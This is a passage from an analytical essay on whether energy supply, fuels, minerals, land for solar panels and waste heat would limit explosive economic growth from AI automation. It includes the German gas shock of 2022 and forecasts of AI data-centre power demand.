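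With s at 6%, the ceiling is about 2 times today's output if σ is 0.2 and 17 times if σ is 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when other inputs double | When they quadruple | When they are 8 times as large | When they are 1,024 times as large | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 16 | 17 |
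| 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 676 | none |

The first doubling looks similar in the last three rows. Growth then stops almost at once at σ = 0.2, while at σ = 0.5 the economy can double about four times in total.

The cost-share rule fails for large shortages because the share itself changes. In the second row, energy's share of spending rises from 6% to 51% by the time other inputs have doubled, so each further shortfall reduces output far more than the original 6% would suggest. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019) proved a general version of this in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. Hulten's rule is the first term of an expansion, and the second term depends on how an industry's share of spending changes with its output. If substitutes are poor, the share rises in a shortage and the losses accelerate. With the second term included, they estimated that the oil shocks of the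 1970s reduced output nearly three times as much as Hulten's rule implies.

### How easily energy can be replaced

The ceiling on output therefore depends mainly on σ, and estimates of σ depend heavily on how long people have to adjust. Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero (2017) combined hundreds of estimates in *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* and found that, on average, a 1% rise in price reduces energy use by about 0.2% in the short run and 0.6% in the long run. These price elasticities approximate σ when energy is a small part of costs. In the formula above, a σ of 0.2 gives a ceiling of twice today's output, and a σ of 0.6 gives a ceiling of 68 times today's output.

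Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, found an even wider gap between short-run and long-run substitution for energy. They fitted a similar production function to American data and found almost no substitution from one year to the next. Over decades, however, high energy prices led companies to develop technology that used less energy, which had much the same effect as a high elasticity of substitution.

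Equipment explains much of the difference. A furnace or a lorry needs a certain amount of energy to run, and its owner can do little to reduce that except run it less. Its replacement can be more efficient, but replacing old equipment takes decades in an ordinary economy. In an economy that doubled every year, half the equipment would be less than a year old, so this delay would largely disappear. Engineers, human or artificial, would still need time to invent more efficient equipment.

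A constant elasticity also ignores physical limits. At σ = 0.5, reaching the ceiling of 17 would require energy use per unit of output to fall by 94%. Software companies or hospitals might manage that, but metalworks could not, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that the chemistry requires. An elasticity estimated from past behaviour, which includes people switching from goods to services, is probably too high for an economy whose main products are steel, machines and power plants.

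### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 Germany faced a large energy shortage of the kind these models describe. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports, and after it invaded Ukraine in February, Germans argued over whether their economy could survive without Russian gas.

In March, Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and seven co-authors published *What if? The Economic Effects for Germany of a Stop of Energy Imports from Russia*, which forecast a loss of 0.5% to 3% of GDP. Their detailed model of trade between industries gave losses well under 1%, so they also tried the simple production function above with very low elasticities, assuming Germany would lose 30% of its gas.

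Critics thought this far too optimistic. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not really work. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned that a cut-off could destroy the whole economy, since so many other industries depend on chemicals. The economist Tom Krebs estimated that interrupted production would reduce GDP by roughly 3% to 8%, and that falling demand would reduce it further.

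The next table shows why such forecasts could differ so much. It applies the formula to a fuel that makes up 1% of an economy's costs, roughly the share of gas in Germany before the crisis.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply falls 10% | If supply falls 20% | If supply falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 11% |
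| 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The loss of output from a 30% cut in energy rises from 2.3% to 11% when the elasticity falls from 0.1 to 0.05. No study could reliably measure such a small difference in elasticity in advance.

Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany from June 2022 and stopped the last flows through the Nord Stream pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes what followed. Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries and cut its consumption by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Chemical companies made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, and bought it abroad instead. Production in energy-intensive industries fell sharply, but total industrial output hardly fell. The economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023.

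Schularick and Moll were both among the nine forecasters, so they were assessing their own side of the argument. Still, the outcome rules out anything close to fixed proportions, under which output would have fallen by a fifth. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the other rows of the table. In January 2022 the German government expected growth of 3.6% that year, but actual growth was under 2%. Gas and other factors, including rising interest rates, both contributed to the shortfall, so the loss due to gas could fit an elasticity of either 0.05 or 0.1. Germany also had a mild winter, large subsidies and several months to fill its gas stores before the cut-off.

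Trade helped Germany because a country short of gas can import ammonia from one with plenty. That would not work if energy were short everywhere, because no country would have cheap ammonia to sell. The German shortage was also small compared with those in the growth models. If other inputs double every year while energy stays fixed, the amount of energy relative to those inputs halves every year.

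### The weak-links argument

Some economists apply the same formula to human labour and conclude that AI will speed up growth only slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, divide production into many essential tasks that either people or machines can do. Because machines improve quickly while people improve slowly, the tasks that people still perform, the "weak links", hold back output however productive machines become at the rest.

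Their main evidence is computers. Chips have tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, as the formula predicts for a plentiful input when σ is below 1. By the same reasoning, if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%, roughly software's current share. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a larger example from Jones, in which half of all inputs to the economy are taken over by AI and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2.

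Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation continues at its historical pace and also speeds up research. Their January 2026 draft, which uses an elasticity of 0.5, puts income per person only 4% above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March draft uses an elasticity of 0.3 and puts the gain in 2060 at 13%. Growth eventually takes off in their model if machines can take over every task, but for 75 years that future is almost indistinguishable from one in which 3% of tasks always need a person.

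The historical pace of automation is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines had taken over and when, a step they describe as the key weak link in their results. They also simulate a faster case, in which all machines improve as quickly as computers have. In this simulation, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

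None of these simulations includes energy. They show how slowly an economy grows when its scarcest input is human work. They assume that this work improves by 0.5% a year while the workforce grows by 1%. Under full automation, human work is no longer scarce and something else becomes the weak link. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that this will happen around 2030, when general-purpose robots arrive, and that the remaining limits will mostly concern energy. The post forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case Jones has since presented.

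It matters whether the weak link is human work or energy, because the two grow at very different speeds. If σ is below 1, output in the long run grows only as fast as the scarcest essential input, plus any improvement in how well the economy uses it. When that input is human work, output grows by between 1% and 2% a year on these assumptions. World solar generation, by contrast, grew by 30% in 2025. The weak-links argument is therefore a good reason to doubt fast growth before full automation, but afterwards its strength depends on how quickly people and machines can expand the energy supply.

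### Energy among the objections to explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* addresses energy directly, grouping it with land and physical capital in one of nine objections to growth of 30% a year. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and only one new bottleneck appeared along the way, when population stopped keeping pace with output. From this history, they use a simple statistical rule to estimate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. The estimate is little more than a starting point, because it rests on a single past case.

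Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much power as humanity uses, and that people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they do now. Even if resource use had to rise in proportion to output, the economy could grow a hundredfold, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year. They conclude that a shortage of these inputs is "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth.

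Energy use could grow a thousandfold, but that margin doesn't show how fast anyone could build the power plants. *Explosive growth from AI automation* discusses speed only for capital in general, noting that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%.

Another part of their argument depends more closely on σ. In their model, growth accelerates if a 1% increase in all the inputs the economy can accumulate raises output by at least 0.68%, because new ideas make up the difference. If the energy supply is fixed and energy accounts for 6% of costs, a 1% increase in the other inputs raises output by 0.94%, well above that threshold. But energy's share of costs rises as it becomes scarce. At σ = 0.5, the share reaches 32% once output has grown a little over fivefold, and the condition then fails. At σ = 0.2, this happens when output has grown by about half. The elasticities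 that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, from 0.45 to 0.87, come from studies of capital and labour, but short-run estimates for energy are much lower.

Erdil and Besiroglu are also far more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti about partial automation. Suppose a tenth of tasks resist automation, σ is 0.5, and machines become infinitely productive at the rest. Output then rises tenfold under Jones and Tonetti's formula but a hundredfold under Erdil and Besiroglu's, because in their model all workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, so each task receives ten times as much input. Moving existing energy between tasks has no such benefit when every task needs it, since a kilowatt-hour moved from one factory to another leaves the total unchanged. However, robots and machinery can move into building power plants.

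### Energy as a product of the economy

The ceilings of 2 and 17 assume that energy supply never grows, but an economy can build more of the equipment that produces energy. If energy's share of spending rose from 6% to 51%, as in the example with σ at 0.2, power plants would become by far the most profitable thing to build.

If energy supply can grow, a low elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs does not prevent rapid growth. Binder's input-output calculation holds production methods fixed, so businesses cannot replace energy with anything else. His modeled economy still doubles in about a year because the power industry grows along with its customers. Since the calculation already assumes that energy cannot be replaced, an energy-based objection to it would have to show that supply cannot keep up with demand.

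Suppose all other inputs double every year for ten years. The table shows how many times larger output becomes at different rates of energy growth.

| Elasticity of substitution | Energy fixed | Energy grows 10% a year | Energy grows 30% a year | Energy doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 14 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 28 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 42 | 190 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 676 | 715 | 791 | 1,024 |

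At σ = 0.2, output ends up about twice as large as it would with no substitution, whether energy grows by 10% or 30% a year. Any other doublings have to come from more energy or from inventions that save it.

The Industrial Revolution is often cited as an example of an economy escaping a fixed input. *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on a recent model of British growth by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital all grew quickly. If land had remained as important as before, rents should have soared, but they stayed almost flat, probably because coal replaced firewood, animal feed and other energy sources grown on land.

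Britain's experience is encouraging about finding new sources of energy, since solar panels could replace coal as coal replaced wood. It is less encouraging about managing without energy, which has no comparable substitute. Britain escaped its shortage of land by using far more energy, and its output per unit of energy fell by almost half as it did so.

Producing more energy also doesn't solve the shortage if the new supply arrives too late. Buyers of large gas turbines now wait two to four years. Over that period supply is nearly fixed and the low short-run elasticities apply, so an economy that would otherwise double every year could stall after its first doubling, even if energy were abundant a decade later. A fixed yearly number of permits could have a similar effect, as could a cap on electricity prices, which would limit the profits that should attract investment in energy.

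A long energy payback time can also stop the energy supply from doubling every year. Building more plants does not help if each one needs something that nobody can make, such as a fuel that is running out or a sunlit site.

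## Limits on size: fuels, minerals, sunlight and waste heat

Fuel, ore and sunny land limit an economy's size, while energy payback time and construction lags limit its growth rate. A limit on size hardly matters while the economy is small, but it eventually stops growth no matter how quickly factories can copy themselves. An economy that doubles every year would reach a limit thousands of times its present use in little more than a decade.

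### The time to reach a ceiling

Suppose that energy use is E₀ today, grows at a continuous rate g and cannot exceed a ceiling C. It reaches the ceiling when E₀e^(gt) = C, so

t = ln(C/E₀) / g.

The time to reach the ceiling depends on the ceiling's logarithm, so even a large error in the ceiling changes that time only modestly. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than expected, growth can last 3.3 doublings longer, since 2^3.3 is about 10. That is 77 years at a growth rate of 0.03 per year, and 3.3 years if energy use doubles annually. An error in the growth rate matters more, because halving the rate doubles the entire time to reach the ceiling.

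*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) applies this formula to sunlight. It puts humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts, slightly more than the 18 terawatts used above. The Earth intercepts about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, 8,600 times as much, so energy use would reach that limit after 13 doublings.

A stock of fuel runs out when total use since the start equals the stock, R. Adding up exponentially growing use gives

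t = (1/g) ln(1 + gR/E₀).

The largest stock Nachtrieb and Smith consider is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could burn. By their figures, it holds 24 million times as much energy as all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium. The table shows how long each source would last if it alone supplied all energy, and includes Nachtrieb and Smith's waste-heat case. The first row and the last column are calculated from their resource figures.

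| Limit | Years at 0.03 per year | Years at 0.15 per year | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil, gas and uranium run out | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 302 | 60 | 13 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C | 333 | 67 | 14 |
| Deuterium in the oceans runs out | 681 | 147 | 34 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's entire output | 1,019 | 204 | 44 |

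At today's rate of use, the fuels in the first row would last about 1,000 years. If use doubled every year, they would last nine years, and the stock of deuterium, which is 24 million times larger, would add only 25 more.

Nachtrieb and Smith also consider a civilisation that spreads to other stars. To keep its energy supply growing at a rate g per year, the radius of its territory must grow at g/3, and its edge reaches the speed of light at a radius of 3/g light years. If g is 0.03 per year, that radius is 100 light years. With annual doubling, it is 4.3 light years, about the distance to the nearest star.

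These dates assume that the growth rate stays constant until each limit is reached. In practice, growth would probably slow as the best sites and deposits ran out, so the formula gives the earliest possible date for each limit.

### Can AI's energy demand keep growing at 15% a year?

The 0.15 column is Nachtrieb and Smith's AI scenario. They report that AI's electricity use has grown at 0.15 per year over the last five years and project that it will match all other electricity use by about 2050. But the chart behind this rate shows the capacity of all data centres, including those not used for AI.

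A bigger problem is that the estimates of 60 and 67 years hold only if the whole world's energy use starts growing at 0.15 per year immediately. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is about 0.25% of its energy. Growing at 0.15 per year, AI's energy use would take 40 years to reach the world's present total, so energy use would equal all the Earth's sunlight after about 100 years instead of 60.

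Such a forecast also depends on the trend continuing for about 22 doublings, and five years of growth at 0.15 is evidence of only one. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow demand: costlier electricity, more efficient hardware, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of human-written text for training. Electricity prices are probably the most reliable of these, because they rise whenever demand outruns supply. But the paper's simulation keeps the growth rates fixed, so it leaves out all of these effects.

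The paper concludes that if AI demand keeps growing, collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step". Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could profit from such a project.

The last column of the table describes an economy in which machines of every kind multiply, as in Binder's calculations, and does not depend on data-centre trends. The slow first doubling would add a few years to each figure.

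### Oil, gas, coal and copper

Particular fuels and metals limit growth much sooner. An economy ten times the present size is 3.3 doublings away. In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much more capital each unit of fuel or metal would require as the best deposits ran out, assuming technology did not improve.

| Resource | Economy 2 times today's size | 5 times | 10 times |
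|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 2 times as much capital per barrel | 3 to 5 times, and only with oil shale | Not possible |
| Natural gas | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 to 4 times |
| Coal | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |

People have extracted roughly 1,570 billion barrels of oil so far. Binder attributes about 500 billion of them to building today's capital and the rest to uses such as driving and heating. Doubling that capital while keeping the economy running would take an estimated 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Growing the economy fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than exists without counting oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated.

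Gas would last longer than oil because people have used only 16% of the recoverable gas, compared with 51% of the oil. There is enough coal for an economy ten times today's size, but miners would have to dig deeper, and Binder expects that burning so much would be catastrophic for the climate. A fast-growing economy would therefore have to leave fossil fuels within its first few doublings and rely on solar or nuclear power, which grow more slowly.

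Metals, unlike fuels, stay in use. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in buildings and machines, so doubling the capital stock means mining about that much again. Ore now contains around 0.5% copper. Binder expects this grade to fall to 0.37% for an economy twice as large and to 0.15% for one ten times as large. Halving the grade doubles the amount of rock that must be processed for each tonne of copper.

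In rock that contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder warns that his estimates probably become unreliable near that concentration. The problem may also come sooner than the table suggests. At today's copper use per unit of capital, growing the economy tenfold would take about 7 billion tonnes of new copper, while estimates of total resources, including undiscovered deposits, are 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

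Substituting aluminium could solve much of the copper problem. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium wire with 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one carries the same current at half the weight. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones.

Other substitutes are worse or cover fewer uses:

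- Some batteries already work without cobalt.
- Magnets without rare earths store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best ones.
- One type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt. The world produces 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for about 19 gigawatts, but another type needs none.

Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the maximum growth rate by only about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings, even without substitution. Mining is a small part of the economy, and most of the metal that growth requires is iron, whose ores vary little in quality.

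However, even iron could run short at these speeds. Miners extract 2.5 billion tonnes of ore a year, and known resources exceed 800 billion. If mining doubled annually, 800 billion tonnes would last just under eight years. After that, the economy would have to recycle, find more ore or process ordinary rock, which contains about 5% iron.

Forecasts that a resource will run out have a poor record, beginning with William Stanley Jevons's 1865 warning about British coal. Forecasters usually underestimated new deposits and substitutes. Such errors would matter less in an economy that doubles every year, because finding twice as much ore as expected would extend the supply by only one year.

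### How much sunlight an economy could use

Nobody could capture all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses an estimate that solar, wind, water and plant fuels could supply 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, given competition for land. Humanity used 162,000 terawatt-hours in 2017. Even the upper figure is about six times that, so energy use could double fewer than three times before reaching it.

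That range assumes that people would give up little land for energy. In the solar design described earlier, each square metre of panel in a sunny place delivers about 40 watts after losses. Panels on a tenth of the world's land would supply around 600 terawatts, about 33 times present use, if enough of that land were sunny. That allows five doublings. Covering all land would allow about eight at most and leave no room for farms, forests or cities.

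The theoretical ceiling of 13 doublings is therefore much too high for an economy that collects its sunlight on land. An economy that doubled every year would run short of land for solar panels in five to eight years, unless it put them at sea or in space, or switched to nuclear power.

### Why energy use warms the planet

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's fuel heats the engine, the tyres, the brakes and the air. Energy from coal, uranium or fusion would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so using it adds heat to what the Earth receives from the Sun. The planet warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. This warming would occur even if the energy source emitted no greenhouse gases.

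The effect is tiny at present. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that human energy use releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added. They estimate the eventual warming as

ΔT = T₀ [(1 + Q/H)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is the starting temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C), Q is waste heat per square metre and H is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. For small amounts of heat, each additional watt per square metre warms the planet by about 0.3 °C.

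Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, also consider detailed climate models. In these models, increasing sunlight by between 10% and just over 21% triggers a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate. The table converts these results and those of Balbi and Lingam's formula into multiples of present energy use.

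| Effect | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Years at 0.03 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C of warming | 80 | 6.4 | 147 |
| 6 °C, possible collapse of biodiversity | 510 | 9.0 | 208 |
| Runaway greenhouse in climate models | 600 to 1,300 | 9.2 to 10.3 | 213 to 239 |
| 42 °C by the simple formula, the Earth starts losing its water | 4,300 | 12.1 | 279 |
| 100 °C at the surface, Nachtrieb and Smith's case | 22,000 | 14.4 | 333 |

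The rows are not fully consistent. The simple formula gives only 7 °C of warming at 600 times present energy use, but in the most sensitive climate model that much energy use is enough to start a runaway greenhouse. The formula ignores atmospheric changes, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat, so Balbi and Lingam treat their warming figures as underestimates. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, get almost the same numbers as the simple formula, but their method is similar, so the agreement is little evidence about the missing effects.

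Waste heat would thus become a serious problem at between 80 and several hundred times present energy use, five to eight doublings before the Earth reaches boiling point in Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation. That calculation also starts from −18 °C, the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 15 °C halves the heat needed to reach boiling point, so the Earth would get there one doubling earlier.

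*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) calls the 67-year figure an upper bound, because people could not survive anywhere near 100 °C. That would be right if all energy use were growing at 0.15 per year. If only data centres grew at that rate, they would take about 70 years to warm the planet by 1 °C and about 80 years to warm it by 6 °C. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) predicts that heat will be AI's main bottleneck "in the coming decades", which also seems too early unless growth speeds up a lot.

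The oceans take years to warm, so an economy that doubled every year could double several times before temperatures fully reflected the heat it was already releasing. This delay would make the problem harder to notice in time.

### Solar power and other ways to limit the heat

Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. A panel warms the planet only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power, since the Earth now reflects 30% of sunlight.

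Real panels add heat because they absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover. If a panel reflects 5% of sunlight and turns 25% into electricity, then on sand that reflects 30%, it absorbs an additional 25% of the incoming sunlight and adds one watt of heat for every watt of electricity. On darker ground that reflects 15%, it adds 0.4 watts. A fusion plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would add three watts per watt of electricity. Hein and Rudelle count no additional heat from solar power, which understates the heat from dark panels in a bright desert.

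An economy running on 600 terawatts of solar power would warm the planet by only about 0.4 °C if each watt of electricity added one watt of heat. It would run out of land before heat became its main problem. Waste heat matters mainly for an economy that avoids the land shortage by using fusion or by beaming solar power down from space, which adds heat just as fusion does.

Such an economy could block some sunlight to offset its waste heat. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that mirrors weighing about 10 million tonnes in total could block 2% of sunlight. But because waste heat grows exponentially, even blocking all sunlight would allow only about 3.5 more doublings before the heat reached the lower runaway threshold. Moving factories and their energy use into space would avoid this limit.

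### Does a limit on energy end economic growth?

The physicist Tom Murphy argues that physical limits must end growth in energy use. He first made the case in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue set at a dinner and published on Do the Math, and later in a journal article, *Limits to economic growth*. The article starts from growth in energy use of 2.3% a year, a factor of ten per century. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over 400 years, and waste heat would boil the oceans at about the same time. Murphy concludes that energy use must stop growing long before either could happen.

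Murphy next asks whether the economy could keep growing without more energy or materials. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy when their output stops growing, but total output still grows tenfold per century. Physical goods would then be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would cost almost nothing relative to incomes. He thinks this is absurd for essentials whose supply is fixed, because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. If physical goods could never fall below a quarter of the economy, total output could double only once more.

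Economists accept the limit on energy but dispute the rest of the argument. In his newsletter Noahpinion, Noah Smith points out that air is essential and finite, yet free, and that attempts to corner a market nearly always fail. The comparison with air is weak because air is free only while supply exceeds demand, and an economy at its energy limit would have no surplus energy.

Robin Hanson gives a better reply in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, on Overcoming Bias. If the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is 1, output can rise without limit on a fixed energy supply, yet energy keeps a constant share of spending and never becomes nearly free. But at an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling calculated earlier is only about 17 times today's output. Murphy's conclusion then holds, but because energy takes up almost all spending instead of almost none.

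Better technology could raise that ceiling. The economist Paul Krugman gave the example of cargo ships, which burn much less fuel per trip when they sail slowly, so a larger, slower fleet can carry the same cargo with less energy. Ugo Bardi, writing for Common Dreams (2014), called this argument an abstract theory with little relation to reality, like Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles can never overtake a tortoise. Murphy adds that many machines are already near their physical limits. Electric motors are 80 to 90% efficient, and LED lamps could improve only about threefold.

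Abbot and Malani found that output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued, the world economy could grow by 1.2% a year with no increase in energy use. Depending on the assumptions, the results of their more detailed models range from a waste-heat limit within a few hundred years to no limit at all.

Hein and Rudelle's conclusions are closer to Murphy's. They find that world GDP has risen with the 1.48 power of energy use, so a tenfold increase in energy goes with a roughly thirtyfold increase in GDP. If that relationship lasted, the economy could grow to 14 times its 2017 size on renewable energy alone. With unlimited fusion power, it could reach 7,000 times that size before total warming passed 7 °C. At 2% growth a year, the economy would reach the renewable limit in 2151 and the fusion limit in 2464.

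Smith also objects that economists' models cover decades, so what happens in 400 years is irrelevant. That defence fails if the economy doubles every year, because 400 years' worth of growth at 2.3% would then take only about 13 years. Once the economy reached the energy limit, it could grow only as fast as better technology and a changing mix of products allowed. At the historical rate of 1.2% a year, the next doubling would take 58 years. AI researchers might find improvements faster, but Hanson expects strongly diminishing returns and doubts that even the value people get from a fixed amount of energy can grow exponentially forever.

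## Electric power as a limit on AI computing today

AI data centres are among the few parts of today's economy that grow as fast as Binder's models predict for a whole automated economy. Their power demand doubles in under a year, while the grids that supply them grow by a few per cent a year. AI companies have partly worked around this gap, but some of their methods work only because AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity.

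### From computing to watts

The power that an AI data centre needs is

watts = (operations per second ÷ operations per joule) × overhead.

A joule is one watt for one second, so operations per joule measure the efficiency of the chips. The overhead is the power used by everything else on the site.

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI, describes the Memphis site where Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 3 model on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It draws up to 700 watts, so it performs about 2.8 trillion operations per joule. Together, 100,000 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second and draw up to 70 megawatts. The site's peak capacity was about 150 megawatts, or 2.1 times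 the power needed for the chips alone.

Published overheads are often much lower because engineers usually divide a building's total energy use by that of all its computing equipment, which includes ordinary processors, memory and network switches as well as AI chips. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, puts this ratio at 1.145 for American AI facilities in 2024. Cooling and electrical losses therefore take about 13% of the power, and even perfect cooling would save no more than that. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the main chips' share of a site's power at about 40%, which gives an overhead of 2.5 relative to those chips alone.

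### How fast AI's power demand doubles

If computing capacity multiplies by C each year and efficiency by F, power multiplies by C/F, provided the overhead stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while their energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year. Power demand therefore grows at a continuous rate of

ln 3.3 − ln 1.4 = 1.19 − 0.34 = 0.86 per year,

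and doubles in 0.69/0.86 = 0.81 years, or about ten months. Without the efficiency gains, it would double in seven.

Direct measurements of sites give similar results. Epoch AI finds that the power of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The International Energy Agency tracks construction by satellite, and its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, a doubling time of less than a year.

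Developers can also reduce the power that a single training run needs by spreading the work over more days. The second and third rows of the table account for this.

| | Yearly growth in computing | Efficiency | Length of run | Power | Doubling time of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.4× | – | 2.4× | 10 months |
| Largest training runs, 2018–2025 | 4.2× | about 1.4× | about 1.4× | 2.2× | 11 months |
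| The same to 2030, if computing growth continues | 4.2× | 1.33–1.52× | 1.1–1.2× | 2.3–2.9× | 8–10 months |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, forecast for 2026 | about 4× | 1.3–1.6× | – | 2.5–3× | 8–9 months |

The third row uses EPRI's assumptions about efficiency and run length. The largest runs already last more than 100 days, and a company that trained for much longer would fall behind its competitors. EPRI therefore expects run lengths to grow more slowly than before, which would make peak power grow faster.

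The IEA also reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. This is much faster than the 40% improvement in hardware because it also reflects better software. Total demand still rises, partly because people use AI more and partly because newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text reply.

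### Present use and forecasts for 2030

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. American data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to Smith and colleagues. The table compares the main forecasts and the doubling times they imply.

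| Forecaster | Quantity | Starting figure | 2030 | Implied doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity use, all data centres, world | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh | 5.2 |
| IEA | Electricity use, AI-focused data centres, world | – | 3 times the 2025 figure | 3.2 |
| Smith and colleagues | Electricity use, all data centres, US | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 3.4 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | Power capacity, AI data centres, US | 5 GW (2025) | over 50 GW | 1.5 |

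The ten-month doubling does not continue in any of these forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. Six more doublings would take five years and bring that to about 1,900 gigawatts, more than half the average output of all the world's power plants today. Unless electricity supply starts growing enormously faster, growth in AI's power use must therefore slow before 2031.

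Even some forecasts presented as continuing the trend assume a slowdown. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that data-centre power needs have roughly doubled every year. If the trend continues, he writes, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. But if half of the 30 gigawatts was in the United States, annual doubling would reach 100 gigawatts in 2028. EPRI's starting figure of 5 gigawatts also looks too low compared with Epoch AI's later world total.

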